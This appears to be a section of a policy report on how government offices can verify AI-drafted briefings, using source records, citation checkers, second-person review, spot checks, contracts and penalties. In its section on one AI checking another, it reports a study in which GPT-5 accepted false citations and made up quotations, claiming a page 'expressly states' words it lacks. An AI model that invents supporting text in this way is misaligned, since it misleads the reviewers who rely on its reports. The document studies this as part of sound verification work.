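One comparison suggests that written answers contain more errors than multiple-choice scores imply. Gosciak and colleagues put 89 questions to a chatbot that the company Nava had built for benefits caseworkers. It got 85% right when it could choose from a list and 76% when it had to write the answer. Ambiguous questions may explain part of the difference. The researchers tested this specialised tool for a 2025 study, and today's best models would probably do better on both versions. But officials ask for written analysis, so a supplier's multiple-choice score would make any tool look safer than it is.

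Errors have plausibly moved from references to reasoning, but nobody has shown this. Reasoning errors could also become a larger share of the total while every kind of error became rarer. Suppose 100 drafts from an older model contained 60 invented citations and 40 omissions or faulty conclusions, and 100 drafts from a newer model contain 3 and 20, respectively. A reviewer who only looks up references could catch 60% of the errors in the older drafts but only 13% of those in the newer ones.

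A department could have specialists mark 20 of its recent AI drafts and count the errors of each kind, then repeat the count when it changes models. The specialists would have to search for evidence before reading each draft. Otherwise they would fail to notice some of the same missing studies as other reviewers, and the count would make the drafts look more complete than they are.

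## Building the check into drafting

A reviewer who receives a finished briefing usually has to work out where each sentence came from before checking it. The drafter can record each source with far less effort, because they should have it open while they write. Each check then takes less work, and reviewers skip checks in large part because of the work involved.

Checking can be built into drafting in six steps. The drafter decides which claims could affect the decision, records the source of each claim, and runs an automatic test to confirm that the sources exist. A second person then compares the claims with the sources, someone searches separately for missing evidence, and the drafter logs the corrections. Auditors and government analysts had versions of most of these steps long before chatbots existed.

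### The claim-and-source record

A claim is decisive if the recommendation, the cost or a main risk would change if it were false. In the made-up Northmere briefing on free bus passes, the number of students is decisive because it determines the cost, but the year the county last changed its bus operator probably isn't. Academic reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested a similar division, in which they would check the citations critical to a paper's framing themselves and leave the less important ones to AI.

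Minor claims still need some checking. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, says in *An Audit Quality Control System* (1993) that a challenger who demonstrates minor errors can cast doubt on the principal finding. South Africa withdrew its whole draft AI policy over a handful of fictitious references. It therefore makes sense to confirm that every source exists, then spend most of the remaining time on the decisive claims.

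For each claim, the drafter records the source, the page and the passage that supports it. These rows are made up.

| Claim | Source and page | Passage | Second person's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northmere has 12,400 college students | Enrolment register, p. 3 | "Total enrolled: 14,200" | Wrong figure |
| Fares are the main reason students miss class | 2024 travel survey, p. 8 | "How do you usually travel to college?" | Not supported |
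| Seven in ten students come by bus | 2024 travel survey, p. 9 | "Bus: 70%" | Supported |

The table has no row for the invented study by Harker and Lyle, because the drafter could not have found a passage to copy and would have had to cut the sentence that cited it. The check works only if drafters copy the passage from the source themselves, because a model asked to fill in the column can make up a quotation as easily as a reference.

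The last column also needs a "partly supported" option. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) distinguishes a relevant passage from a sufficient one. For example, a company's policy might require regular reviews of who has access to its systems without naming anyone to carry them out. A study of bus passes in one city is relevant to a claim about bus passes in general, but doesn't establish it.

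### Testing that the sources exist

Software can extract the references from a draft and look for them in publication databases. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 references, 33 of which had problems such as wrong titles or untraceable sources. RefChecker found 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 good references but missed 15 of the bad ones.

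HalluCiteChecker can run offline on an ordinary laptop in seconds (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), so staff could use it on a confidential draft without sending the text to an outside service. But the databases it searches are strongest in computer science, so it would probably flag a genuine study of bus fares as fake.

False alarms take up most of a checker's time when invented references are rare. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests the detection of false references on a set of 2,526 real and false ones. In its main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working from memory caught 92% of the false references and wrongly flagged 16% of the real ones. Suppose 20 references in 1,000 are false, which is close to the 1.9% that one study cited by Badalova and Mayr estimated for the working-paper site SSRN in 2025. The model would then flag about 18 false references and 157 real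 ones, so roughly nine out of ten flags would be false alarms.

Letting a model search databases didn't solve this. GPT-5.1 caught 97% of the false references when it could look them up, but it also flagged 48% of the real ones, because it tended to treat any reference missing from a single database as invented. A two-stage design did much better, catching 99% of the false references and wrongly flagging 4% of the real ones. A conventional program settled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to an AI model. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

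Policy papers are likely to produce more false alarms than academic ones because they cite departmental reports, datasets and web pages that scholarly databases often lack, and they cite recent work. GPT-5.1 without database access wrongly flagged 41% of real papers in the main comparison and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

A high catch rate alone is a poor reason to buy a citation checker. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 citations known to be invented, but the test included no genuine citations, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored 100.

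### Comparing claims with sources

The Northmere travel survey would pass an existence test because it is real, but it didn't ask why students miss class. Someone has to read the source to catch that, and GAO has the most demanding established procedure for doing so. Its auditors link every sentence in a draft report to the evidence behind it, which they call indexing. Then, in a step called independent referencing, an analyst who didn't work on the report opens each link and passes or fails the sentence (GAO, 2019).

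Under GAO's guide, referencers should be experienced as well as independent. They check figures against the team's files or recalculate them, and assess whether the conclusions follow from the findings. They also look for evidence in the files that contradicts the report. The team has to document what it did about each comment.

But a referencer works from the evidence the team collected. If the Northmere drafter had never found the neighbouring county's failed scheme, it wouldn't be in the files for a referencer to notice. The guide also warns that referencing comes "far too late" to deal effectively with a badly designed study.

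GAO calls the process taxing but doesn't say how many hours it takes. At an illustrative three minutes a sentence, a referencer would need 20 hours to check a 400-sentence report. The evidence that the process works is mostly indirect. GAO reviews its own quality control every year, and every three years a team of international auditors inspects the records to see how well indexers and referencers did their jobs. These reviews are good evidence that the checking takes place, but GAO doesn't report what share of errors referencers catch.

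*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) sets out a more flexible system for British government analysts. It gives four roles to each piece of analysis. The commissioner asks for the work, the analyst does it, the assurer checks it, and the approver confirms that the checking was adequate. One person can hold several roles on a quick job, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. Analysts keep logs of their data, assumptions and decisions, and the assurer reports errors to them.

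The book defines analysis broadly enough to include an evidence review drafted by a model. A department that follows it therefore already requires a second person to check such a review, which is a clearer rule than most of the AI guidance gives. But the book uses "verification" to mean checking that analysis meets its design requirements. An assurer could do that without opening every source, so the department would still have to specify that the review be checked against its sources.

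Analysts put more effort into assurance where an error is likely or would do serious harm. When time runs short, they should deal with the greatest risks first and set out the remaining limitations in an assurance statement. The department remains responsible for analysis it commissions from outsiders.

The AQuA Book illustrates its advice with cases but gives no error rates. In one case, the Department for Education's quality assurance missed an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25, and the department then commissioned and published an independent review. The energy department trains staff on a model with deliberately planted faults. If it recorded how many of the faults staff found, it would have the catch rate that GAO's accounts lack.

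In the US, Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in the finished analysis that agencies circulate, and to describe anything that affects a source's credibility. Directive 203 requires them to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments. The analyst drafting the report does most of this work, so it adds to drafting time. A minister would also benefit from seeing information separated from judgment, but describing sources well doesn't prove that a second person opened them.

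### When one AI checks another

A department could try to save the second person's time by having another model do the comparison. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, tested this with 14 model set-ups and real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs. Verma changed some citations to point to an unrelated case and others to point to the wrong page of the right case.

The models caught at least 93% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic, without checking that it supported the claim. The mistake with the Northmere survey is of the same sort, since the survey is about students and buses.

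In one example, a filing quoted a court on the need to read statements in context, and the altered citation led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and made up a sentence that it attributed to the page. About two-thirds of the missed errors that Verma examined came with an explanation of this kind, claiming that the page "expressly states" words that weren't there. A reviewer who read only the explanation would have become more confident in a false citation.

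A simple word search would have caught many of the wrong pages that GPT-5 accepted. When the citation included a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92% of the time. An office that records supporting passages can search for every one of them without using AI.

Verma also told the models to check the page itself and look for quoted words. The models then caught more errors but also flagged more good citations.

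| Checker | Task | Errors caught | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | Find faulty references | 97% | 51% |
| HalluCiteChecker (Badalova and Mayr) | Find faulty references | 55% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Kim and colleagues) | Find false references | 92% | 16% |
| Two-stage design (Kim and colleagues) | Find false references | 99% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning (Verma) | Find wrong pages in court opinions | 60% | 13% |
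| Claude Opus 4.6 (Verma) | Find wrong pages in court opinions | 37% | 4% |

*GhostCite* (2026) reported far worse results when it asked 13 models with online search to classify 100 references as valid or invalid. Half were valid, so guessing would have scored about 50%, but the models averaged 38%. These results probably differ from those of Kim and colleagues because the two studies used different models, references and instructions. Kim and colleagues found that rewording the instructions could change a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. Newer models may do better on all these tests, but a department should test its own checker on its own papers, using known errors.

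An AI check is riskiest when a person looks only at the citations it flags. Suppose a briefing has 40 citations, two of which don't support their claims. At the rates for GPT-5.4 in the table, the checker would flag about five good citations and one of the two bad ones. The other bad one would pass without anyone opening the source. It is therefore safer to use an AI check to add rows to the second person's list than to remove them.

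### Showing the source beside the claim

Parlex, a British government tool for searching parliamentary records, writes summaries with links to the speeches and answers they draw on. It also outlines AI-generated text in pink, according to *Parlex*, the record of the tool published by the science department (DSIT). Users are responsible for verifying what they find, and the tool's "about" page warns them never to treat a summary as a definitive source. By December 2025, about 400 civil servants had registered for the pilot, and DSIT was still evaluating the tool. Its record has no figure for how often users open the links.

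The students in the small study by Ouyang and Narechania mostly ignored the links they saw, but visible sources can still help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with AI help. They relied less on the AI's wrong answers when those answers came with sources.

The format also matters. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 members of the American public judged facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an AI's explanation of whether the fact was right.

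Overall accuracy was similar in the three groups, but this hides a large difference in how many errors they caught. If A is the share of judgments that were correct and R is the share of answers people accepted, the share of wrong answers they caught is

½ × (1 + (A − R)/0.3)

For the group with the full article, A was 85.7% and R was 71.5%, which gives 74%.

| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Wrong answers caught |
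|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 86% | 74% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 | 83% | 81% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 81% | 40% |

The group with AI explanations scored well overall mainly because they accepted nearly every answer, and most answers were right. People with the three paragraphs were faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors. This is good evidence for putting the supporting passage in the claim-and-source record. But the full article may work better for answers that combined several parts of it, so the record should also link to the full text.

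Irons and colleagues excluded articles where participants had hardly opened the material, so these figures cover only people who looked at it. An office where half the reviewers never look at the material would catch far fewer errors.

### Searching for what the draft left out

None of these comparisons would find the Westholm scheme. Someone has to search for evidence using the original question, preferably before reading the draft, and then compare the results with the draft's references. They should look specifically for places where the policy failed.

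Software is good at finding gaps in a document when it has a list of what the document should contain. Saha and Shukla's system compares an organisation's security policies with a standard list of 1,007 security controls and reports which elements are missing. Policy questions seldom come with such a list, but an office can write a short one before drafting starts. For free bus passes, the list might include other counties that have tried them, students who don't travel by bus, and what happened when the funding ended.

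The searcher should also record where they looked and which dates the search covered. For example, according to DSIT's record, Parlex covers Hansard only from 2020, so a search there would miss a relevant debate from 2018.

### A briefing with 40 claims

Suppose the full Northmere briefing cites 25 sources and makes 40 factual claims, 12 of them decisive. The times below are illustrative. The ten minutes for each decisive claim matches the average time people spent per task when they checked AI research reports for *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), though those tasks may have been harder or easier.

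| Step | Who does it | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List the claims and mark the 12 decisive ones | Drafter | 40 |
| Record source, page and passage (40 × 5) | Drafter | 200 |
| Run the existence test and look up 13 flagged sources | Drafter | 40 |
| Compare 12 decisive claims (10 minutes each) and 28 others (3 minutes each) with their sources | Colleague who didn't draft | 204 |
| Search for missing evidence | Specialist who hasn't read the draft | 120 |
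| Correct nine errors and log them (9 × 4) | Drafter | 36 |
| **Total** | | **640** |

That is about ten hours and 40 minutes, roughly half of it the drafter's time. The figure of 13 flags is based on assuming one invented source and a tool that wrongly flags half of the real ones, as RefChecker did.

The record doesn't save much time overall. It takes the drafter 200 minutes and saves the colleague 196, if it cuts the colleague's time on each minor claim from ten minutes to three. Its main benefit is that the drafter has to open the sources.

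Whether the full procedure is worth doing depends on the decision. It would take about eight times the 1.3 hours that Copilot saved on a report in the Department for Business and Trade's trial. For a less important paper, the office could record and compare only the 12 decisive claims, which would cut the total to about seven hours. The other 28 claims would get only an existence test, and the briefing should disclose this, much as an AQuA assurance statement would.

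Suppose the first draft had 12 errors. The catch rates in the first two rows below come from RefChecker's result and from the participants who saw three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. The other rates and all the starting numbers are made up.

| Error | In the draft | Share caught | Expected to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | 1 | 97% | 0.0 |
| Unsupported citation | 4 | 81% | 0.8 |
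| Wrong figure | 3 | 80% | 0.6 |
| Missing study or fact | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Conclusion that does not follow | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **12** | | **3.4** |

Missing evidence and faulty conclusions made up only a third of the original errors but make up more than half of those that remain. A reader who spot-checked the references in the final version would probably find nothing wrong. Catching the faulty conclusions also depends on the colleague asking, as a GAO referencer does, whether each conclusion follows. If the colleague only compared claims with sources, both would probably remain.

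### How each step turns into box-ticking

People can fill in every column of the record without checking anything, so each step needs evidence that would look different if nobody had done the work.

| Step | How it decays | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing decisive claims | The drafter marks claims that are easy to support | A claim in the recommendation that has no mark |
| Recording sources | The drafter finishes the text first, then has a model fill in the passages | Forty rows created within minutes, or passages that a word search can't find in the source |
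| Existence test | Staff dismiss every flag because most are false alarms | Flags closed without a link or a copy of the source |
| Comparison | The colleague ticks "supported" after reading only the claim | Sources never opened, or a deliberately wrong row that passes |
| Search for missing evidence | The searcher reuses the draft's own references | No search terms or dates, or no source that the draft lacked |
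| Correction log | Staff log spelling and tone but leave out factual errors | Factual changes between the first and final drafts that aren't in the log |

The findings column becomes more informative as records accumulate. Suppose 5% of claims in an office's drafts are unsupported and the second person catches 80% of those, rejecting about 4% of all claims. The chance of rejecting none of the 40 claims in one briefing is 0.96⁴⁰, or about 20%, so a single clean record means little. The chance of rejecting none in five such briefings is 0.96²⁰⁰, or about one in 3,500.

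The drafts might be better than the office assumed. If 1% of claims were unsupported, five clean briefings in a row would happen about 20% of the time. To tell whether the drafts are good or the colleague is missing errors, the manager can put a few wrong rows into the next record and see whether the colleague rejects them.

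## Making a named person answer for the check

A claim-and-source record makes checking easier, but a colleague with a deadline still needs a reason to open the sources. In the earlier example with made-up numbers, checking one reference took an official ten minutes and was worth about two minutes of their time. If four people shared the blame for errors, it was worth about 30 seconds. Making one named person responsible brings the value back up to two minutes, which is still less than the ten minutes the check takes. The office also has to make it more likely that a skipped check will be discovered, or make the consequences more serious when it is.

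### Signatures and disclosure

The best example of certification comes from a court. After a clerk used AI to draft a faulty order, Judge Wingate's office in Mississippi began requiring a printout of every case that a draft cites. An inspector can ask to see those printouts, whereas a signature alone would show only that somebody signed.

South Africa's Department of Home Affairs has promised to build "AI checks and declarations" into its internal approvals. Its announcement doesn't specify what an official must do before making a declaration. Nobody seems to have measured whether such declarations reduce errors in government, and the experience of the courts is discouraging.

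People can evade certification by signing without opening anything, or by signing because a junior colleague said the paper was fine. Narrow wording makes this riskier for the signer. An official might write, "I opened the sources for claims 1 to 12 on 3 March and found the recorded passages. I did not check claims 13 to 40." If that is false, it is easy to disprove, and the official can't later claim to have meant only that they had read the paper. Checking can take hours and signing only a minute, so a department that requires the signature without allowing time for the checks will mostly get signatures from people who haven't done them.

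People disagree more about disclosing AI use. Supporters can point out that most managers in the Australian Copilot trial couldn't confidently identify Copilot's output, so they didn't know which drafts needed extra care. Moonstone reported that Malatsi, the South African minister who withdrew the draft AI policy, suggested that failing to disclose AI use had turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem.

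The opposing worry is that disclosure rules lead officials to hide their use of AI. If only papers with disclosed AI use get a ten-hour check, an official who admits using AI waits longer for clearance than a colleague who hides it. Staff already disclose little. The study of British and Swedish parliamentary texts found no disclosures, although it flagged hundreds of texts as probably containing AI writing.

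Knowing that AI wrote a draft may not make reviewers more careful either. The closest thing to a test of disclosure is the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, in which the label on a document had no significant overall effect on how well private-sector managers caught errors.

Both sides could accept a rule that every important paper gets the same check, whether or not its author used AI. Honest staff would then lose nothing by disclosing that they used it. Malatsi made part of this argument to Parliament, ITWeb reported, saying that some people will fail to disclose "whether intentionally or unintentionally" and that departments therefore need internal safeguards.

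An office can also measure how honestly staff disclose AI use by comparing their disclosures with software logs. Suppose the logs show that staff used the department's AI tool on 60 of 100 papers, but only 15 papers disclose it. Staff then failed to disclose AI use on at least 45 papers. The true number could be higher, because the department's logs don't record chatbot use on personal phones.

### How many references to open

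Senator Slotkin's unannounced inspections are a real example of spot checks, but her office hasn't reported the results. Probability theory is a better guide to what a spot check can do.

At least six of the 67 references in South Africa's draft AI policy were fictitious, according to Moonstone's *Draft AI policy scrapped after fake citation findings*. Suppose a reviewer had picked ten references at random and looked them up. The first fictitious reference had a 57/67 chance of being outside the sample. If it was, the second had a 56/66 chance, and so on. The chance of missing all six was

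57/67 × 56/66 × 55/65 × 54/64 × 53/63 × 52/62 ≈ 0.36

so the reviewer had about a 64% chance of finding at least one. In general, if D of N references are false and the reviewer opens n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − C(N − D, n)/C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Opening 20 references would have raised the chance to 89%.

The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every false reference they open. This assumption is reasonable for invented studies, but not for real studies that don't support the claim they are cited for. In the last row of the table, the reviewer notices such a mismatch half the time.

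| Faults among 67 references | Open 10 | Open 20 | Open 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 invented | 64% | 89% | 99.7% |
| 2 invented | 28% | 51% | 84% |
| 1 invented | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 6 unsupported, each noticed half the time | 38% | 63% | 88% |

The last row applies only to a reviewer who reads the sources, not to one who just confirms that they exist.

In the other published cases, the chance that a small check would have found a problem varies widely. South Africa's immigration white paper had 102 hallucinated references out of 148, so a random check of three would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one. The US children's health report had about seven apparently nonexistent sources among 500, so a random check of 20 would have had only a 25% chance. Long reference lists therefore need larger samples or the software test described earlier, which can check whether every reference exists.

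A sample with no false references is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 16 of the 67 references were false, about 1 in 20 random samples of ten references would include none of them. But a single false reference is enough reason to look up all the rest. After a sample of 20, looking up the other 47 would take almost two and a half hours at three minutes each.

The reviewer should choose the sample of references to check, because a drafter asked for ten will pick good ones. The sample should come from the final version, in case someone adds references late, as Home Affairs believes happened with its white paper.

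Spot checks also change the drafter's incentives. In the made-up example, a false reference had a one-in-20 chance of being traced to the official and would then cost them 900 minutes. Suppose the office also re-checks a share s of all references and always recognises a false one. The chance that a false reference catches up with the official becomes 1 − 0.95(1 − s), so a check is worth

0.05 × 0.9 × 900 × (1 − 0.95(1 − s)) minutes

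This reaches the ten minutes that the check takes when s is about 21%. The office could check every reference in one paper out of five, or a fifth of the references in every paper. At ten minutes a reference, either option would take a reviewer an average of more than two hours per paper for papers with 67 references.

But spot checks lose this power as models improve. If only 1% of references are faulty, checking one is worth at most 0.01 × 0.9 × 900 ≈ 8 minutes to the official, even if the office is certain to find every fault. The office would then have to impose heavier consequences, or assign someone to check and give them time to do it.

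### Planted errors and approval times

When real errors are rare, planting some can restore reviewers' incentive to check. If an office adds enough false rows to its claim-and-source records to make about 5% of rows false, reviewers can no longer assume that the next row is fine, and the office always knows when they miss a planted error. If missing one meant redoing half a day's checking, a ten-minute check of a row would save about as much time, on average, as it took.

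Britain's energy department already trains staff on a model with deliberate errors, but people expect errors in a training exercise. A routine test would put a few errors into ordinary work every month. Staff can defeat the test by warning each other, and a manager can make the office look good by planting only errors that are easy to find. The main burden is the time it takes to prepare the errors and remove them all before the paper leaves the office.

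Monitoring approval times takes less work, since office software often records them already, as the case system in Brazil's Federal District does. The programming experiment described earlier gives some reason to look into very quick approvals.

Checking a paper with 12 decisive claims takes at least 24 minutes, even if the reviewer spends only two minutes on each, so a manager could reasonably ask about an approval that took four minutes. But if reviewers know that the office judges them by time, they can leave the file open without reading it, and if it judges them by how often they reject text, they can reject text over minor punctuation. Review times and rejection rates are therefore more useful for choosing which papers to spot-check than for rating staff.

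### Contract terms for consultants

Australia's Department of Finance has changed the standard documents that government bodies use to hire from two panels of approved suppliers. The hiring body must now decide whether to consent to AI use. If it consents, the supplier must describe which systems it will use, how, and to what extent. The supplier may then use only approved systems, and must check the quality of their output and keep detailed records. The undated email announcing the terms doesn't mention Deloitte's report on jobseeker penalties, so it's unclear how far that case prompted them.

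The records are the most useful part, because the client can ask to see them. The phrase "quality assurance checks" is as vague as the wording in most rules for civil servants, and a supplier could satisfy it by proofreading. The new AI clauses also require those checks only where the client has consented to AI. If the client refuses consent and the supplier uses AI anyway, the supplier has clearly breached the contract, but the client needs some other way to find out.

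The Digital Transformation Agency has separate model clauses, which appear to be optional. One requires suppliers to watch for banned AI systems in their own supply chains. Suppliers may not yet be able to show an auditor that they comply, according to *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons.

Australia's supplier code also allows for heavier consequences. According to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement*, a supplier that doesn't meet the code's ethical requirements may lose the chance to bid, have to take remedial action or have its contract cancelled. This list doesn't show how often departments have used these powers.

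Deloitte's penalty was a refund of just over A$97,000, CFO Dive reported, or about 22% of the original contract value. Checking all 141 references at ten minutes each would have taken 23.5 hours and cost A$7,050 at an illustrative A$300 an hour. If the refund were the only cost of publishing false references, a consultancy that knew its draft contained some would expect to save money by checking only if it put the chance of exposure above about 7%. The damage to Deloitte's reputation presumably cost it more than the refund, but a little-known supplier has less reputation to lose.

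Clients also tend to rely on the supplier's account of what went wrong. After the press reported the errors, Deloitte told the Department of Finance in September 2025 that it had conducted "a full review of the deliverable" and had nothing more to report. The corrected version published the following month had 14 fewer references. This doesn't contradict Deloitte's statement, but a list of the references it had checked, with the result for each, would have been much better evidence than its assurance.

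A stronger contract would require the supplier to deliver the report with a record of the source for each claim, and would let the client check 20 randomly chosen references before paying the final instalment. The check would take the client about three hours and twenty minutes, and both sides would know who was responsible for doing it.

### Letting outsiders test the sources

Publishing a source list takes almost no work if the drafter has kept one, and it lets people outside the office check the analysis. Outsiders found the errors in all seven published cases discussed earlier. Exact page numbers would make checking easier and expose a drafter who had never opened the source.

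Fear of embarrassment can also lead an office to publish less. When Home Affairs withdrew its white paper's whole reference list, it left readers with no references to check. Other offices might conclude that a report without footnotes is safer. An office that wants credit for openness should replace a faulty list with a corrected one and mark the changes.

Courts can force an institution to answer for a false source if someone brings a case. South Africa's Labour Court criticised a commissioner at the CCMA, the public body that settles workplace disputes, for relying on a judgment that did not exist. According to Bizcommunity's *Labour Court slams CCMA commissioner for relying on AI hallucination*, the commissioner had allowed former Post Office employees to pursue unfair dismissal claims while the company was in business rescue, a procedure for firms in financial trouble. Like the US ruling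 on teen pregnancy grants, this case is evidence that judges can catch such errors in official work. But litigation is an expensive way to check references, and most briefings never reach a court.

Caputo proposes giving US agencies a reason to prepare for court review. An agency would add a dossier to its official record for each AI system it used, covering the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Courts would defer more to agencies that had audited their AI tools against set standards. Agencies could reuse one audit for many decisions, which would keep the cost down.

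The proposal would create a strong incentive to test AI tools, but the dossier describes the tool rather than the document. A well-audited model can still misdescribe a study in a particular report, and the dossier wouldn't cover a chatbot used without permission. For policy analysis, the agency would also need to give the court the claim-and-source record.

### Penalties, and who receives them

Announcing a penalty doesn't ensure that it is carried out. In May, the director-general of Malatsi's department said the department intended to finish the process against its two suspended officials within 60 days, or by late July. It is unclear whether the hearings have ended.

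Disciplinary delays are common in the South African public service, where more than 4,000 public servants face delays of over 18 months (Mashilo, 2026). A penalty that might arrive in two years gives an official little reason to spend ten minutes checking a reference today, and a long suspension is hard on an official who did nothing wrong.

Some organisations may have had no cases to decide. Dorset Police, in England, searched for disciplinary proceedings over the misuse of AI at work between January 2023 and May 2026 and found none. Perhaps nobody misused it, or nobody noticed, or managers dealt with it informally. One police force can't establish a pattern, but staff are unlikely to worry much about a penalty their organisation has never used.

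The dispute over the two suspended communications officials is about who had a duty to check. The case for holding the drafters responsible is that they knew they had used ChatGPT and their superiors didn't. In EWN's *Malatsi says there'll be consequences for those responsible*, Malatsi spoke of "a feeling of being misled" and suggested that the department had assumed contributors would act with professional integrity.

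The members of Parliament who worried about scapegoats also have a good case, because the approvers could have looked up the references without knowing about ChatGPT. It may be hard to show that the drafters broke a clear rule, since the department didn't say it would formalise its expectations on disclosure and validation until after the failure. The department says it doesn't treat AI use itself as misconduct.

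Home Affairs suspended a chief director and a director, who are senior managers, so the blame does not always fall on junior staff. But neither department's suspensions included ministers or members of the Cabinet, which had approved both documents. A Cabinet can't reasonably be expected to look up 67 references, but it could reasonably ask who had looked them up and refuse to consider the paper until it got a name.

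A fair system would therefore penalise people for breaking a duty they had accepted. A drafter who makes up a supporting passage has broken one, and so has a manager who certifies a check that never took place. A reviewer who reports an error they missed shouldn't face the same penalty, because colleagues would learn to keep quiet about theirs. Managers who demand a certificate but refuse to allow time for the check should be held responsible for that decision.

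### Rules announced and rules applied

After a scandal, governments announce new rules much faster than they show that anyone follows them. News reports can differ even on whether a rule exists. The Citizen's *AI policy collapse forces reset* reports that South Africa's communications department has imposed an internal policy on responsible AI use. Moonstone reported after the May hearing that the department had begun to develop such a framework and was working with the National School of Government on wider guidance.

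| Change | What has happened | What would show that staff now check |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa's communications department: internal AI rules and new drafting processes | Two suspensions and an outside panel for the rewritten policy | Records of source checks on other policies |
| South Africa's Home Affairs: AI checks, declarations and a review of documents since November 2022 | Two suspensions and the appointment of two law firms | The number of documents reviewed and faults found |
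| Australia's Department of Finance: AI terms for suppliers | New templates issued to government bodies | Supplier records that a client has tested |
| Deloitte's partial refund in Australia | The department received the money | A sample of references from Deloitte's later reports |
| Florida's rule that court filings must verify their authorities (2026) | The rule changed in May | Fewer false citations in a random sample of filings |
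| Idaho's instruction to check every figure and statement (2026) | Legislative staff received the guide | Finished summaries traced to their sources |

South Africa's panel of seven unpaid outside experts will review the rewritten AI policy and replace flawed citations, according to *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026). That should make this document more reliable. The department's next policy on another subject will be a better test of its new processes, because the panel probably won't be there to check it.

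Parliament has also had trouble following the work. In November, officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). Officials may have a proper reason to wait for their minister's authority, but Parliament can't oversee a new checking process unless someone describes it.

### Work that nobody has time to check

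Some uses of AI produce more claims than anyone can check before the deadline. If a minister needs a briefing in an hour and the draft has 12 decisive claims, checking them against their sources at ten minutes each would take two hours. An office can bar such uses of AI, shorten the briefing or accept the risk of relying on unchecked claims.

The Australian state of Victoria imposed a ban for a different reason. A child protection worker used ChatGPT in December 2023 to draft a report for a court and entered sensitive personal information. The state's information commissioner ordered the department responsible to block several AI tools for two years, according to HRD's *ChatGPT-generated report leads to GenAI ban at DFFH*. An auditor can easily test a block by trying to open the site on a work computer. But a block doesn't cover personal phones, and it also stops harmless uses such as tidying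 up an email.

Supporters of a ban can argue that an unchecked draft is worse than a short answer because it looks finished. Opponents can reply that hurried officials made mistakes before AI, and that a current model may well be more accurate than a tired official working from memory. That objection is fair if the official would otherwise guess, but weaker if they could consult a colleague who knows the subject and ask how they know.

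Limiting unverified claims seems better than banning AI. An official with an hour left could use AI to find material, give the minister the four facts they had time to verify, and label anything else as unchecked. The Congressional Research Service does something similar when it answers an urgent request with only the most important information. The minister gets less detail this way, and officials can evade the limit by leaving off the labels. If a decision is hard to reverse and needs more than four verified facts, the remaining choice is to postpone it.

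### Judging an office

Outsiders rarely have time to re-check all of an office's work, but they can ask for records that would be hard to produce if nobody had checked it.

| What to ask for | An answer that counts as evidence | An answer that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The person who checked a particular paper | A name other than the drafter's, with the sources that person opened | "It went through clearance" |
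| Claim-and-source records for five recent papers, chosen by you | Passages that you can find in the sources, and some claims that the checker rejected | A policy that requires such records |
| The latest spot check | Who drew the sample, its size, the faults found and what happened next | "We carry out regular quality assurance" |
| The latest planted-error test | Errors planted and caught, by type | The number of staff trained |
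| A consultant's report | The supplier's records and the client's own sample of references | A letter from the supplier |
| A paper with too little time for a full check | A shortened version, or a list of unchecked claims | "Staff always check everything" |
| A paper that a reviewer stopped | Both versions and the reason for the change | "We have never had a problem" |
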